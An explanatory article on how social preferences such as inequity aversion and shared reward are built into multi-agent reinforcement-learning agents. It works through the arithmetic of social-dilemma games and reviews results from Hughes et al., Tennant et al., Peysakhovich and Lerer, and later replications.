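# Social preferences in multi-agent reinforcement learning and the range of human moral views

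## Learning agents, social dilemmas and social preferences

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a number called a reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Engineers use the method to train teams of robots and programs that play board games. Other researchers use it to study an older question from economics and psychology, which is when individuals who each pursue their own reward will cooperate and when they will leave everyone worse off.

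For this second purpose, researchers often give the agents a *social preference*, a concern for something besides the agent's own payoff, usually the payoffs of others. In practice, this is a term in the formula for the agent's reward. For example, a designer who wants agents that dislike unequal outcomes reduces an agent's reward whenever payoffs differ, then looks at what the agents learn to do. The result depends on the learning rule, the game and the formula.

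### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement-learning agent observes a *state* (whatever it can perceive of its situation), picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. A good policy earns a high *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

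Q-learning is among the simplest ways to find a good policy. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number is a running estimate of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

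Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" picks the highest value in the table for that state. The term in brackets is the gap between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap the agent closes in each update.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of Q-learning agents on repeated two-player games, with α = 0.01, γ = 0.90 and every table entry starting at 0. The state was the pair of moves from the previous round. Suppose both players cooperated last round, then one defects while its partner cooperates again, which earns the defector 4 points in their Prisoner's Dilemma. The entry for "defect after mutual cooperation" moves from 0 to 0.01 × (4 + 0.90 × 0 − 0) = 0.04. If the agent makes that move in that state again when the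 best entry for the following state is 0.02, the new value is 0.04 + 0.01 × (4 + 0.90 × 0.02 − 0.04), or about 0.08. Over thousands of rounds, the "max" term, which is the best entry for the following state, passes the value of later rewards back to the moves that led to them. An agent that always took the action with the highest value could get stuck on the first one that earned a reward, so Tennant and colleagues started with entirely random play and steadily lowered the share of random moves to zero. A run lasted 10,000 rounds.

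Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis. According to a page at Royal Holloway, University of London, Watkins and Dayan published the first rigorous proof that it converges in a 1992 paper. The proof covers one agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed, and it requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. With a second learner, the rules no longer stay fixed, because each agent is part of the other's environment and changes as it learns. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, accept this changing environment as a feature of the real situations they want to model.

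An agent's best policy depends on its partner's policy, which the partner is still learning. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Tennant and colleagues, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4. With a discount factor of γ = 0.90, receiving r points in every round forever is worth 10r. Against a partner that always cooperates, constant defection is therefore worth 40 and constant cooperation 30. Against a partner that cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, constant defection earns 4 points once and 2 in every later round, which is worth 22 in total, so constant cooperation is better at 30.

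### Three dilemmas on paper

A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent is tempted to act in a way that leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it. The smallest version has two players who simultaneously choose to "cooperate" or "defect". It has four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator (*exploitation*), and S for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma when R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and when it involves greed, fear or both. *Greed* means T > R, so exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than cooperating with it. *Fear* means P > S, meaning that it is better to defect if the partner is going to defect. Both terms describe payoffs, not the agent's emotions.

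Tennant and colleagues used three classic games with these payoffs:

| Game | Both cooperate (R) | Defect against a cooperator (T) | Cooperate with a defector (S) | Both defect (P) | What drives defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | greed and fear |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | fear |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, somebody has to do a chore that each player would rather leave to the other. If nobody volunteers, both get 1, the worst payoff in the game, so a player who expects the other to hold back does better to volunteer. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects its partner to cooperate does better to hunt the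 stag, which gives 5 instead of 4, while one who expects its partner to defect does better to take the hare, which gives 2 instead of 1.

Greed and fear are separate problems for a designer of social preferences, because a penalty for getting ahead of others counters greed but does not change fear.

### Dilemmas spread over space and time

Cooperating in a matrix game means choosing a single action, but Leibo and colleagues point out that in a fishery or an irrigation system it is a way of behaving over time, it comes in degrees, and people choose it while seeing only part of what the others are doing. They therefore modelled the dilemma as a *Markov game*, which can have many states. Each player observes part of the current state and picks an action. The combined actions, with some element of chance, determine the next state and each player's own reward. A matrix game is the special case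 with a single state. In the Markov version, "cooperate" and "defect" refer to classes of policies, and the agent has to learn the skills that either one requires.

Leibo and colleagues tested whether a Markov game is a dilemma by training some policies under conditions that encouraged defection and others under conditions that encouraged cooperation. They then matched the policies against each other and calculated R, P, S and T from the returns. They used two games: Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can temporarily knock each other out with a beam, and Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more if both are close by when one catches the prey. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, which the payoffs alone could not have predicted. The hard thing to learn is hitting a rival with the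 beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

Much of the later work uses two Markov games for larger groups, Cleanup and Harvest. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes versions in which five players move about a grid, each seeing only a small window around itself, and earn 1 point per apple. Any player can also fine another with a beam, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the player who fires it.

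*Cleanup* is a public goods game, in which someone must make a sacrifice to provide something everyone shares. Apples grow in a field watered by an aquifer some distance away, which steadily fills with waste. The apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and above a certain level they stop growing. Each episode starts just above that level, so someone has to leave the field and clean the aquifer before anyone can eat. But each player would earn more by staying in the field while the others clean.

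In the commons game *Harvest*, players eat apples from a shared stock that they can exhaust. Apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if three or more apples are close by, and a 0.5% chance if only one is. If there are none, the spot stays empty until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. The group does best if players leave some apples in each place, but each player gains immediately by taking them. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch never grows back once a player eats its last apple.

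Harvest derives from a game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). A self-interested agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. In a group, such agents did well at first, while they still wandered more or less at random. Then they learned to harvest efficiently, and after roughly 900 episodes the stock of apples began to collapse. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as at the start of training. Results later improved because the agents learned to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them harvesting. Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary self-interested learners did not reach a good outcome for the group in either Cleanup or Harvest. In both games, defection is rewarded immediately and the damage comes later,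 which makes the connection hard to learn.

### Rewards from the game and rewards from the designer

An agent's *game reward* (called "extrinsic reward" in the technical literature) is the payoff the environment gives it, such as a point for an apple. An *intrinsic reward* is one that the designer computes to give the agent a motive, and either adds to the game reward or uses in its place. Hughes and colleagues add it to the game reward, while the moral agents of Tennant and colleagues learn from it instead of the game reward. In both cases the learning rule stays the same and only the number R that goes into it changes.

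McKee and colleagues explain why this can alter behaviour using interdependence theory, from social psychology. In that theory, people in an experiment receive a "given" table of payoffs from the rules, convert it according to how much they care about the other person, and act on the "effective" table that results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a pure altruist's reward would be whatever its partner earns. If the partner cooperates, the altruist gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting; if the partner defects, the altruist gets 4 and 2. Cooperation is now better in both cases. A competitor, whose reward is its own payoff minus its partner's, gets 0 for cooperating and 3 for defecting if the partner cooperates, and −3 and 0 if the partner defects. Defecting therefore gains the competitor 3 in both cases, compared with 1 in the original game.

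The altruist and the competitor both have *payoff-based* preferences, which depend only on who receives how much. A *norm-based* preference depends on whether the agent's action followed a rule, such as not defecting on a partner who has just cooperated. An agent with that rule can treat two outcomes differently because of what happened before them, even if the payoffs are identical. Tennant and colleagues found that earlier work had mostly used intrinsic rewards for payoff-based traits, and that research on norm-based agents was limited.

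Tennant and colleagues tie the distinction to three moral frameworks, or families of theories about what makes acts right. Under *consequentialism*, the morality of an act depends on its results. In its best-known form, Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, an act is moral if it maximises the total utility of everyone in the society. Under *norm-based* or *deontological* ethics, classically associated with Immanuel Kant, an act is moral if it accords with duty, which Tennant and colleagues take to mean that it does not contradict the society's external norms. Under *virtue ethics*, which goes back to Aristotle, agents should act in line with inner virtues such as fairness or care. Agents can weigh virtues differently, and a virtue may itself concern either results or rules.

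### Measuring how a group does

A single agent's return measures how well it has learned. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number is adequate when there are several agents whose interests partly conflict. They track total reward, equality, sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, agents collect their rewards) and peace (the share of time agents spend in play rather than knocked out). In their commons game, total reward recovered while peace declined.

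Tennant and colleagues compute three measures for two players and sum each over all rounds. All three use the game rewards, regardless of the intrinsic reward the agents learned from. *Collective return* is the sum of both players' rewards. The *equality score* divides the difference between the two rewards by their sum and subtracts the result from 1, so equal payoffs score 1. *Minimum return* is the lower of the two rewards.

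Collective return, equality and minimum return can rank outcomes in opposite ways. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a round of exploitation gives the players 4 and 1, and a round of mutual defection gives them 2 each. Exploitation has the higher collective return, 5 against 4, but mutual defection has the higher equality score, 1 against 0.4, and the higher minimum, 2 against 1. Equality and minimum return can also conflict. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, exploitation gives the players 5 and 2, and mutual defection gives them 1 each. Mutual defection scores higher on equality, 1 against about 0.57, but leaves even the worse-off player with less. Whether a social preference "improved outcomes" therefore depends on the measure, and choosing a measure is partly a moral decision.

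Equality scores are also hard to compare across papers. Payoffs of 4 and 1 score 0.7 under Hughes and colleagues' formula but 0.4 under Tennant and colleagues'. Hughes and colleagues also use each player's total for the whole episode, while Tennant and colleagues score each round. Two players who took turns exploiting each other for these payoffs would therefore be perfectly equal by the first method, but would score 0.4 in every round by the second.

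### One kind of preference, many kinds of people

Tennant and colleagues write that they undertook their 2023 study because most existing models have focused on single types of social preference, while a broad range of moral preferences probably exists within and across societies. These two claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. Tennant and colleagues conclude that building any one moral theory into agents, without regard to how it interacts with others, risks producing societies of exploiters or of agents that cannot defend themselves.

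The statement about models concerns papers available in 2023. Tennant and colleagues support it with five examples from 2017 to 2019, including Hughes and colleagues' paper, but give no count to show that most models fit it. "Single type" can mean either that each agent has only one kind of concern or that every agent in a group has the same one (a *uniform population*, as opposed to a *mixed population*). McKee and colleagues criticised uniform populations in 2020 and trained mixed ones. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge this exception, though the members of those groups differed only in how they wanted reward divided between themselves and others. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) is an exception in the other sense, because it combines altruism and fairness in one agent. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in learning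 agents, still criticises most reinforcement-learning frameworks for capturing only part of the psychology and philosophy of moral reasoning.

A survey of computer science could not settle the statement about people. Tennant and colleagues base it on the continuing debate between the three moral frameworks, on studies in moral psychology, and on the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. The debate among philosophers is the weakest support, because people can disagree about theory and still make much the same choices. The phrase "within and across societies" also covers two possibilities that call for different models. A realistic model needs a mixed population if people in the same society disagree, but several uniform populations, one for each society, could be enough if the disagreement is only between societies.

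## Simulations of agents averse to unequal rewards

*Inequity aversion* is a dislike of earning less or more than others. The usual formula for it comes from an experimental economics paper, *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999). Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people often share fairly when two of them bargain, yet act as if they were purely selfish in competitive markets. They proposed that some people are selfish, that others will give up money to make payoffs more equal, and that the rules of the game determine which type shapes everyone's behavior.

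### Envy and guilt in one formula

For two players, Fehr and Schmidt define the utility of player i as

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

Here x_i is player i's own payoff and x_j is the other player's. The term with α lowers utility when the other player has more, and the term with β lowers it when player i has more. Since "max" turns a negative difference into zero, only one term can apply at a time. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the first envy and the second guilt, though in a learning agent each name refers only to a number that the designer subtracts from the reward.

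In Fehr and Schmidt's model, β measures how much a person dislikes being ahead, and α measures how much they dislike being behind. Someone who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the same person would throw the dollar away just to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt find that implausible, so they keep β below 1. They set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind and has α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that α is at least as large as β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

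With n players, each player compares itself with every other and averages the results:

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_j - x_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(x_i - x_j,\,0)$$

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the weight of inequality the same in large and small groups. A player's utility does not depend on inequality among the other players or on anyone's intentions, so inequity aversion is a payoff-based preference. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter to people, but modelling them would have required a more difficult kind of game theory.

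### The Prisoner's Dilemma with guilt

The formula changes the Prisoner's Dilemma of Tennant and colleagues only where the two players earn different amounts:

| Outcome for the player | Game payoff | With envy and guilt | With β = 0.5 and α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 4 | 4 − 3β | 2.5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | 1 | 1 − 3α | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

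Exploiting a cooperator puts the player 3 points ahead, so it is worth 4 − 3β, which is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation once β exceeds 1/3. Guilt therefore removes greed from the game. It doesn't affect fear, because guilt applies only to a player who is ahead, and a player who cooperates with a defector is behind. Cooperating with a defector gives at most 1 point and defecting gives 2, so mutual defection remains stable however large β is. Inequity aversion doesn't lower the payoff from mutual defection either, because both players earn the same.

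The resulting game has the same structure as a Stag Hunt, so whether a player does better to cooperate depends on how likely its partner is to cooperate. For a player with β = 0.5 and no envy (α = 0), cooperating is better only if that probability is above 2/3. If α is also 0.5, the probability must be above 5/6, because envy makes it worse to be the only one who cooperates.

Envy can add fear to a game that had none. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a lone volunteer gets 2 points while the other player gets 5, so an envious volunteer's utility is 2 − 3α. Once α exceeds 1/3, this is less than the 1 point that both players get if nobody volunteers. Guilt stops a player from exploiting a volunteer once β exceeds 1/3. If α is at least as large as β, as Fehr and Schmidt assume, any player with enough guilt not to exploit a volunteer also has too much envy to volunteer alone.

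In larger groups with mixed preferences, a minority can therefore change how the majority behaves. Fehr and Schmidt show that under some conditions one selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equality. Under other conditions, a few inequity-averse players give a selfish majority a reason to contribute.

### Comparing rewards over time

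Other researchers gave this formula to learning agents before Hughes and colleagues did. In work from 2002, agents used it to divide computing jobs between processors. In 2008, de Jong and colleagues applied it to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game* (2014) recounts how they extended the game to many players, who demanded shares one after another, with the last player getting whatever remained. Groups of up to 100 agents reached an agreement and kept to it. *Human-inspired Computational Fairness* (de Jong and Tuyls, 2011) also modelled human fairness in agents that faced social dilemmas. However, Hughes and colleagues point out that the formula applies directly only to games with a single state.

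In Cleanup and Harvest, players earn rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at any single step is misleading. Suppose two players take turns eating one apple per step. At every step, one earns 1 and the other earns 0, a gap of 1. The gap is also 1 at every step if one player eats every apple, so the formula assigns the same total inequality to equal sharing and complete monopoly.

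Hughes and colleagues solve this by comparing running totals that gradually fade. Each player j has a smoothed reward, or trace:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

At each step the old trace shrinks by the factor γλ, and the new game reward r is added to it. Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that the designer chooses. With γλ = 0.9, for example, the gap between two players who take turns settles at about 0.5, while the gap between a monopolist and a player with nothing approaches 10. An agent then learns from this reward:

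$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

The last term of the published equation mistakenly uses the index j in place of i, so it subtracts one trace of player j from another. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the intended form. To calculate it, an agent needs to know every other player's trace, which Hughes and colleagues let their agents observe at each step.

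Smoothing also increases the effect of a given weight. An agent that is ahead of everyone and eats another apple adds 1 to its own trace. The resulting penalty is β at that step, βγλ at the next, and so on, for a total of β/(1 − γλ). With γλ = 0.9, the total is ten times β. A weight of 0.05 is therefore a much stronger motive in these games than it would be in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

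### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents using asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). Each agent has a neural network that produces a policy, the "actor", and an estimate of future reward, the "critic". When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Twenty-four copies of each agent played simultaneously in separate runs of the game. The comparison agents used the same method but learned only from their game rewards.

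Any agent could use the fining beam. Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately, choosing the weights by trying a range of values. Their strongest results came from α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. These weights produced cooperation in two particular games and are not estimates of how much people care about inequality.

In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents kept the apples growing. Two of the five regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more than the selfish agents did. According to Hughes and colleagues, an agent that is ahead soon learns by trial and error that cleaning shrinks the gap, because it lets more apples grow for the others to eat. Envy did not help, because a fine may stop a free rider from eating but does not make cleaning more rewarding.

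Harvest had the opposite result. Guilt helped only slightly, even when all five agents had it, while a single envious agent was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. This agent fined those who took too much, and they learned to take less. The formula explains the fines, since in a two-player comparison α = 5 makes it worth giving up 1 point to take 1.2 points from someone who is ahead, and the beam takes 50.

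Each fine removes 51 points from the collective return, as much as the group earns from 51 apples, so the return rose much less than the number of apples eaten. Hughes and colleagues describe this solution as grossly inefficient and compare it with laboratory experiments in which people spend a lot on punishment.

### Bringing the consequences forward

In both games, selfish agents struggle to connect defection with the damage it does later. Working out which earlier action caused a later outcome is called *credit assignment*. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion makes credit assignment easier by giving agents an early signal. A guilty agent that takes too many apples gets a penalty as soon as it pulls ahead, long before the apples run out. An envious agent gets a penalty when it falls behind, so it fires its beam while the others are still over-harvesting.

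They tested this by delaying the penalties. In Cleanup, delayed guilt penalties no longer improved the collective return, and in Harvest, delayed envy penalties did not lead to effective policing. This is good evidence that timing matters, but weaker evidence for the early-warning account, because a delayed penalty also punishes whatever the agent is doing when it arrives. For example, an agent that took too many apples and then went to clean could be penalized while cleaning.

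Hughes and colleagues also give a simplified argument for guilt. Suppose that in the short term a cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount d, regardless of what the others do. If x of N players cooperate, a defector is ahead of the group's average by (d − c)x/N. With guilt, the defector's short-term payoff becomes

$$d - \beta\,\frac{(d-c)\,x}{N}$$

while a cooperator, who is never ahead of the average, still gets c. Cooperation pays better even in the short term once x/N is greater than 1/β.

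The share of cooperators cannot exceed 1, so this requires β > 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. (The threshold was lower in the Prisoner's Dilemma because defecting there also takes 2 points from the partner immediately.) Smoothing makes β > 1 unnecessary because the penalty for one apple recurs at every step. With β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.95, these penalties add up to the full value of the apple.

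The argument may also explain why the two games differ. Guilt requires some cooperators from the start, since a defector among defectors is not ahead of anyone. According to Hughes and colleagues, agents in Cleanup learn early on to act in ways that produce several cooperators, while agents in Harvest learn to defect first. Those early defectors make envy useful, because agents can only begin policing when there are defectors to fine. The explanation fits both results, but Hughes and colleagues had results from only these two games.

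### Dictator games on a grid

Hughes and colleagues also checked whether their agents would act on inequity aversion when there was no dilemma to solve. In the Dictator Game, a standard laboratory experiment, one person decides how much of a sum to give to an anonymous stranger. A selfish person would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%. The simulated versions put two agents in separate rooms with apples and a button:

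| Game | Starting position | What the button does | Which agents pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | The left agent has all the apples | Moves the left agent's uneaten apples to the right | Guilty agents |
| Give | The left agent has twice as many | Adds apples on the right at no cost to the left agent | Guilty agents |
| Take | The left agent has twice as many | Lets the right agent remove the left agent's uneaten apples | Envious agents |

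A rational selfish agent would never press any of the buttons, and the selfish learners behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed the buttons in Dictate and Give significantly more often, even though in Dictate this could only reduce their own game reward. Envious agents in Take removed the other agent's apples without gaining any themselves.

The experiment confirms that smoothed traces can produce the behaviour the original formula predicts. Pressing the button directly reduces a penalty that the designers put into the reward, so the result is not independent evidence about human motives. The Take game also shows that inequity aversion differs from kindness, because an envious agent can reduce inequality by making another agent worse off.

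### What the agents were meant to explain

The main weakness Hughes and colleagues admit is that guilty agents are easy to exploit. They infer this because guilt produced cooperation only when a large part of the group had it. The evidence is indirect, since cooperation could break down in a mixed group without any selfish agent gaining from it. But the Prisoner's Dilemma shows how exploitation can happen. A guilty player who expects cooperation and meets a defector gets 1 point while the defector gets 4, and guilt gives the guilty player no way to respond.

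They list other limits too. The agents react to rewards players have already received, not to rewards they predict, which can mislead them in games with a lot of chance. The designer also has to choose how many agents in the group have each preference, and the right choice depends on the game.

Hughes and colleagues wanted to understand which individual tendencies lead people to cooperate in groups, and to build agents with the same tendencies. They did not reward every agent for the group's total, because that would have assumed the concern for others whose origin they wanted to explain. Their project was narrower than modelling morality, although Tennant and colleagues later used an equality-seeking reward to represent a moral virtue. Hughes and colleagues needed a motive that some people have and that leads to cooperation, but they did not need to claim that morality requires equal payoffs.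 A critic can fairly say that the agents capture only a small part of moral life, but this does not undermine what the experiment was meant to show.

### Later tests

The findings have not held up equally well in newer experiments. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained the same kind of inequity-averse agent with another learning method, proximal policy optimisation. Cooperation collapsed in their seven-agent version of Harvest. The final collective return averaged −1,935 over eight runs, as the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Hughes and colleagues used different groups, maps and learning method, so this result does not directly contradict theirs. It does show that the outcome depends heavily on the set-up, and that envy can lead to feuding instead of policing.

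Strong guilt also failed in their version of Cleanup, where agents stopped eating altogether. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to the reward traces, which record only past rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river counts as poor, even though apples are about to grow for it, and an agent that has just eaten an apple counts as rich. Refusing to eat is therefore the simplest way to avoid the penalty. This explanation is consistent with the arithmetic of smoothing, since an apple stops being worth eating once its recurring penalties total more than 1 point.

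To correct the comparison, Mohamed and colleagues added an estimate of what each agent would earn in the future. They also removed the need for agents to see each other's rewards, which they consider unrealistic because people can see what others do but not how rewarding it is. Each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then uses what it has learned to estimate the others' rewards from what it observes of them. With both changes, each of the five agents in Cleanup did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and the poorest agent earned more than twice as much as under the original method.

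But these results came from agents that could see the whole map. When each agent saw only a 15 × 15 window, the size that Hughes and colleagues used, the estimate of future earnings became misleading and cooperation collapsed again. Adding the same estimate also destroyed cooperation among agents that saw the others' true rewards.

Other experiments also show that agents can be equally badly off, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* compares inequity-averse agents with agents that value both the other player's reward and an even division of it. The agents with this combined preference also learn from expected future rewards instead of past ones. In a two-player Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time, both of them learned to clean in nine of ten runs, compared with two of ten for the inequity-averse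 pairs. In two-player Harvest, selfish agents exhausted the apples but scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality. They collected 0.49 points per step, inequity-averse agents 0.43, and agents with the combined preference 0.72. The Harvest figures come from a single random seed, so the small difference between selfish and inequity-averse agents means little. The selfish agents' equality score is more informative, because it shows that when everyone overuses the commons together, there is almost no inequality for agents to dislike.

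Equal payoffs become a questionable goal when the agents are unequal. Fehr and Schmidt used equality as their standard because people in an experiment enter the laboratory as equals and receive their roles at random. Demir and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their Harvest game, five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. With the usual formula, the low earners fell behind even when they behaved exactly like the others. Their envy penalty grew so large that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

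To fix this, Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's trace from 0, the lowest value it has reached so far, to 1, the highest. A trace that has ranged from 2 to 10 and now stands at 6 counts as 0.5. Agents then compare how well each player is doing relative to that player's own past range. Demir and colleagues also let the designer give more influential agents a stronger social motive, and replaced full knowledge of others' traces with estimates that agents pass on when they meet. With these changes, both groups took part in the harvest and attacked each other less. Rescaling is also a moral choice, because it counts low earners as fairly treated if they do well for low earners, even though they get a third as much for the same apple. Someone who thinks equal work deserves equal pay would reject this definition of fairness, even if it leads to cooperation.

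Another difficulty is that designers usually set the weights to whatever values work best. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried instead to derive a weight from data on 40 participants. The participants chose between a safe payoff and a gamble, sometimes on behalf of a partner, and regularly rated their happiness. Here "guilt" means the extra drop in happiness when a partner loses because of the participant's choice. It is a response to having caused harm, and a person can feel it without having more than anyone else.

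Mehta and Shah estimated a weight of 1.118 and gave it to learning agents, which chose the safe option 45.9% of the time. People choosing for themselves and a partner did so 48.4% of the time, and agents with a weight of exactly 1 did so 39.8% of the time. The estimate is too uncertain to support Mehta and Shah's conclusion that human data can replace some tuning by hand. Its standard error is 7.39, so the data are compatible with a large positive weight, zero or a large negative weight. They also trained each version with only one random seed, so the difference between the results for weights of 1 and 1.118 may not come from the weights.

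## Simulations of other single preferences: shared reward, reciprocity and influence

Inequity aversion does not penalize an agent when everyone is equally badly off. A designer can avoid this by making the agent's reward depend on how much the others get instead of on how unequal the rewards are. Tennant and colleagues' examples of single-preference work include such shared reward, a form of reciprocity, a motive to influence others, and a moral theory expressed as weights on different people's welfare.

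### Adding a share of the partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, call an agent prosocial if it learns from a mixture of its own game reward and its partner's:

$$U_i = (1-w)\,R_i + w\,R_j$$

An agent with w = 0 is selfish, one with w = 0.5 weights both rewards equally, and one with w = 1 counts only its partner's reward.

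In the Stag Hunt, what prevents cooperation is doubt about the partner. With the payoffs used earlier (5 for hunting together, 4 for taking the hare while the partner hunts, 1 for hunting alone and 2 if both take hares), a selfish player who thinks its partner will hunt with probability p expects 5p + (1 − p) from hunting and 4p + 2(1 − p) from taking the hare. Hunting is better only if p is above 1/2. For a prosocial player, hunting alone is less bad, because the partner still gets 4, and abandoning a hunting partner is worse, because the partner then gets only 1. In terms of the four payoffs R, T, S and P, the player hunts if p is above

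$$p^* = \frac{(P-S) - w\,(T-S)}{R+P-S-T}$$

With the payoffs above, this threshold is (1 − 3w)/2. A player with w = 0.2 needs only a 20% chance that its partner will hunt. When w is 1/3 or more, the threshold is zero or less, so the player hunts whatever it expects its partner to do.

The threshold affects what the players learn as well as what they do in one round. Peysakhovich and Lerer consider players who act on their beliefs about their partner and adjust them after seeing what the partner did. If both players' beliefs start above their thresholds, they hunt, become more confident in each other, and keep hunting. If both start below, they settle on hares. A lower threshold therefore widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting.

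One prosocial player may be enough for both players to end up hunting. If it hunts whatever its selfish partner does, the partner grows more confident that it will keep hunting, until hunting is the partner's best choice too. The prosocial player then earns 5 points per round instead of 2, so a designer who only wants one agent to get a high game reward can still have a reason to make that agent care about the other.

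### When one prosocial agent is enough

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this on pairs of learning agents. Hunting together gave 2 points, foraging gave 1 whatever the partner did, and the loss from hunting alone varied. Setting w to 0.5 for one agent helped almost as much as setting it for both, but neither guaranteed success, because w = 0.5 only halves the threshold in the formula. A forager in this version scores the same whether or not the partner hunts, so T equals P and the threshold reaches zero only at w = 1.

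With more than two players, the result depended on who was connected to whom. In one experiment, five agents played the Stag Hunt with their neighbours, each choosing one action for all of its games. Making one agent prosocial had little effect when every agent was linked to every other, but when four agents were linked only to a fifth in the centre, making the central agent prosocial made the whole group much more likely to hunt.

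Prosociality was least effective in the weak-link game. Five players each choose an effort level from 0 to 5. A player's effort reduces its own reward, and the lowest effort in the group determines how well the joint project does. The group coordinated poorly on high effort even when all five agents were prosocial and the project's rewards were high. An agent that works harder than the least active member helps nobody, so concern for the others gives it no reason to raise its effort before they do.

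Similar differences appeared in games on a grid. In one, picking a young plant gave 1 point to the player who picked it, while picking a mature plant gave 2 points to each player. A single prosocial agent could help, because even players moving at random sometimes picked a mature plant, and both then learned the benefit of waiting. Such an agent helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag chased the nearer player. That player usually met the stag alone, lost points and learned to avoid it before the two had ever caught it together.

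A shared reward can remove both greed and fear from the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas guilt removed only greed. With payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 2, exploiting a cooperator is worth 4 − 3w to a prosocial player, and cooperating with a defector is worth 1 + 3w. Once w exceeds 1/3, cooperating is better whether the partner cooperates or defects. But Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and recommend shared rewards for games like the Stag Hunt, where both players want the same outcome.

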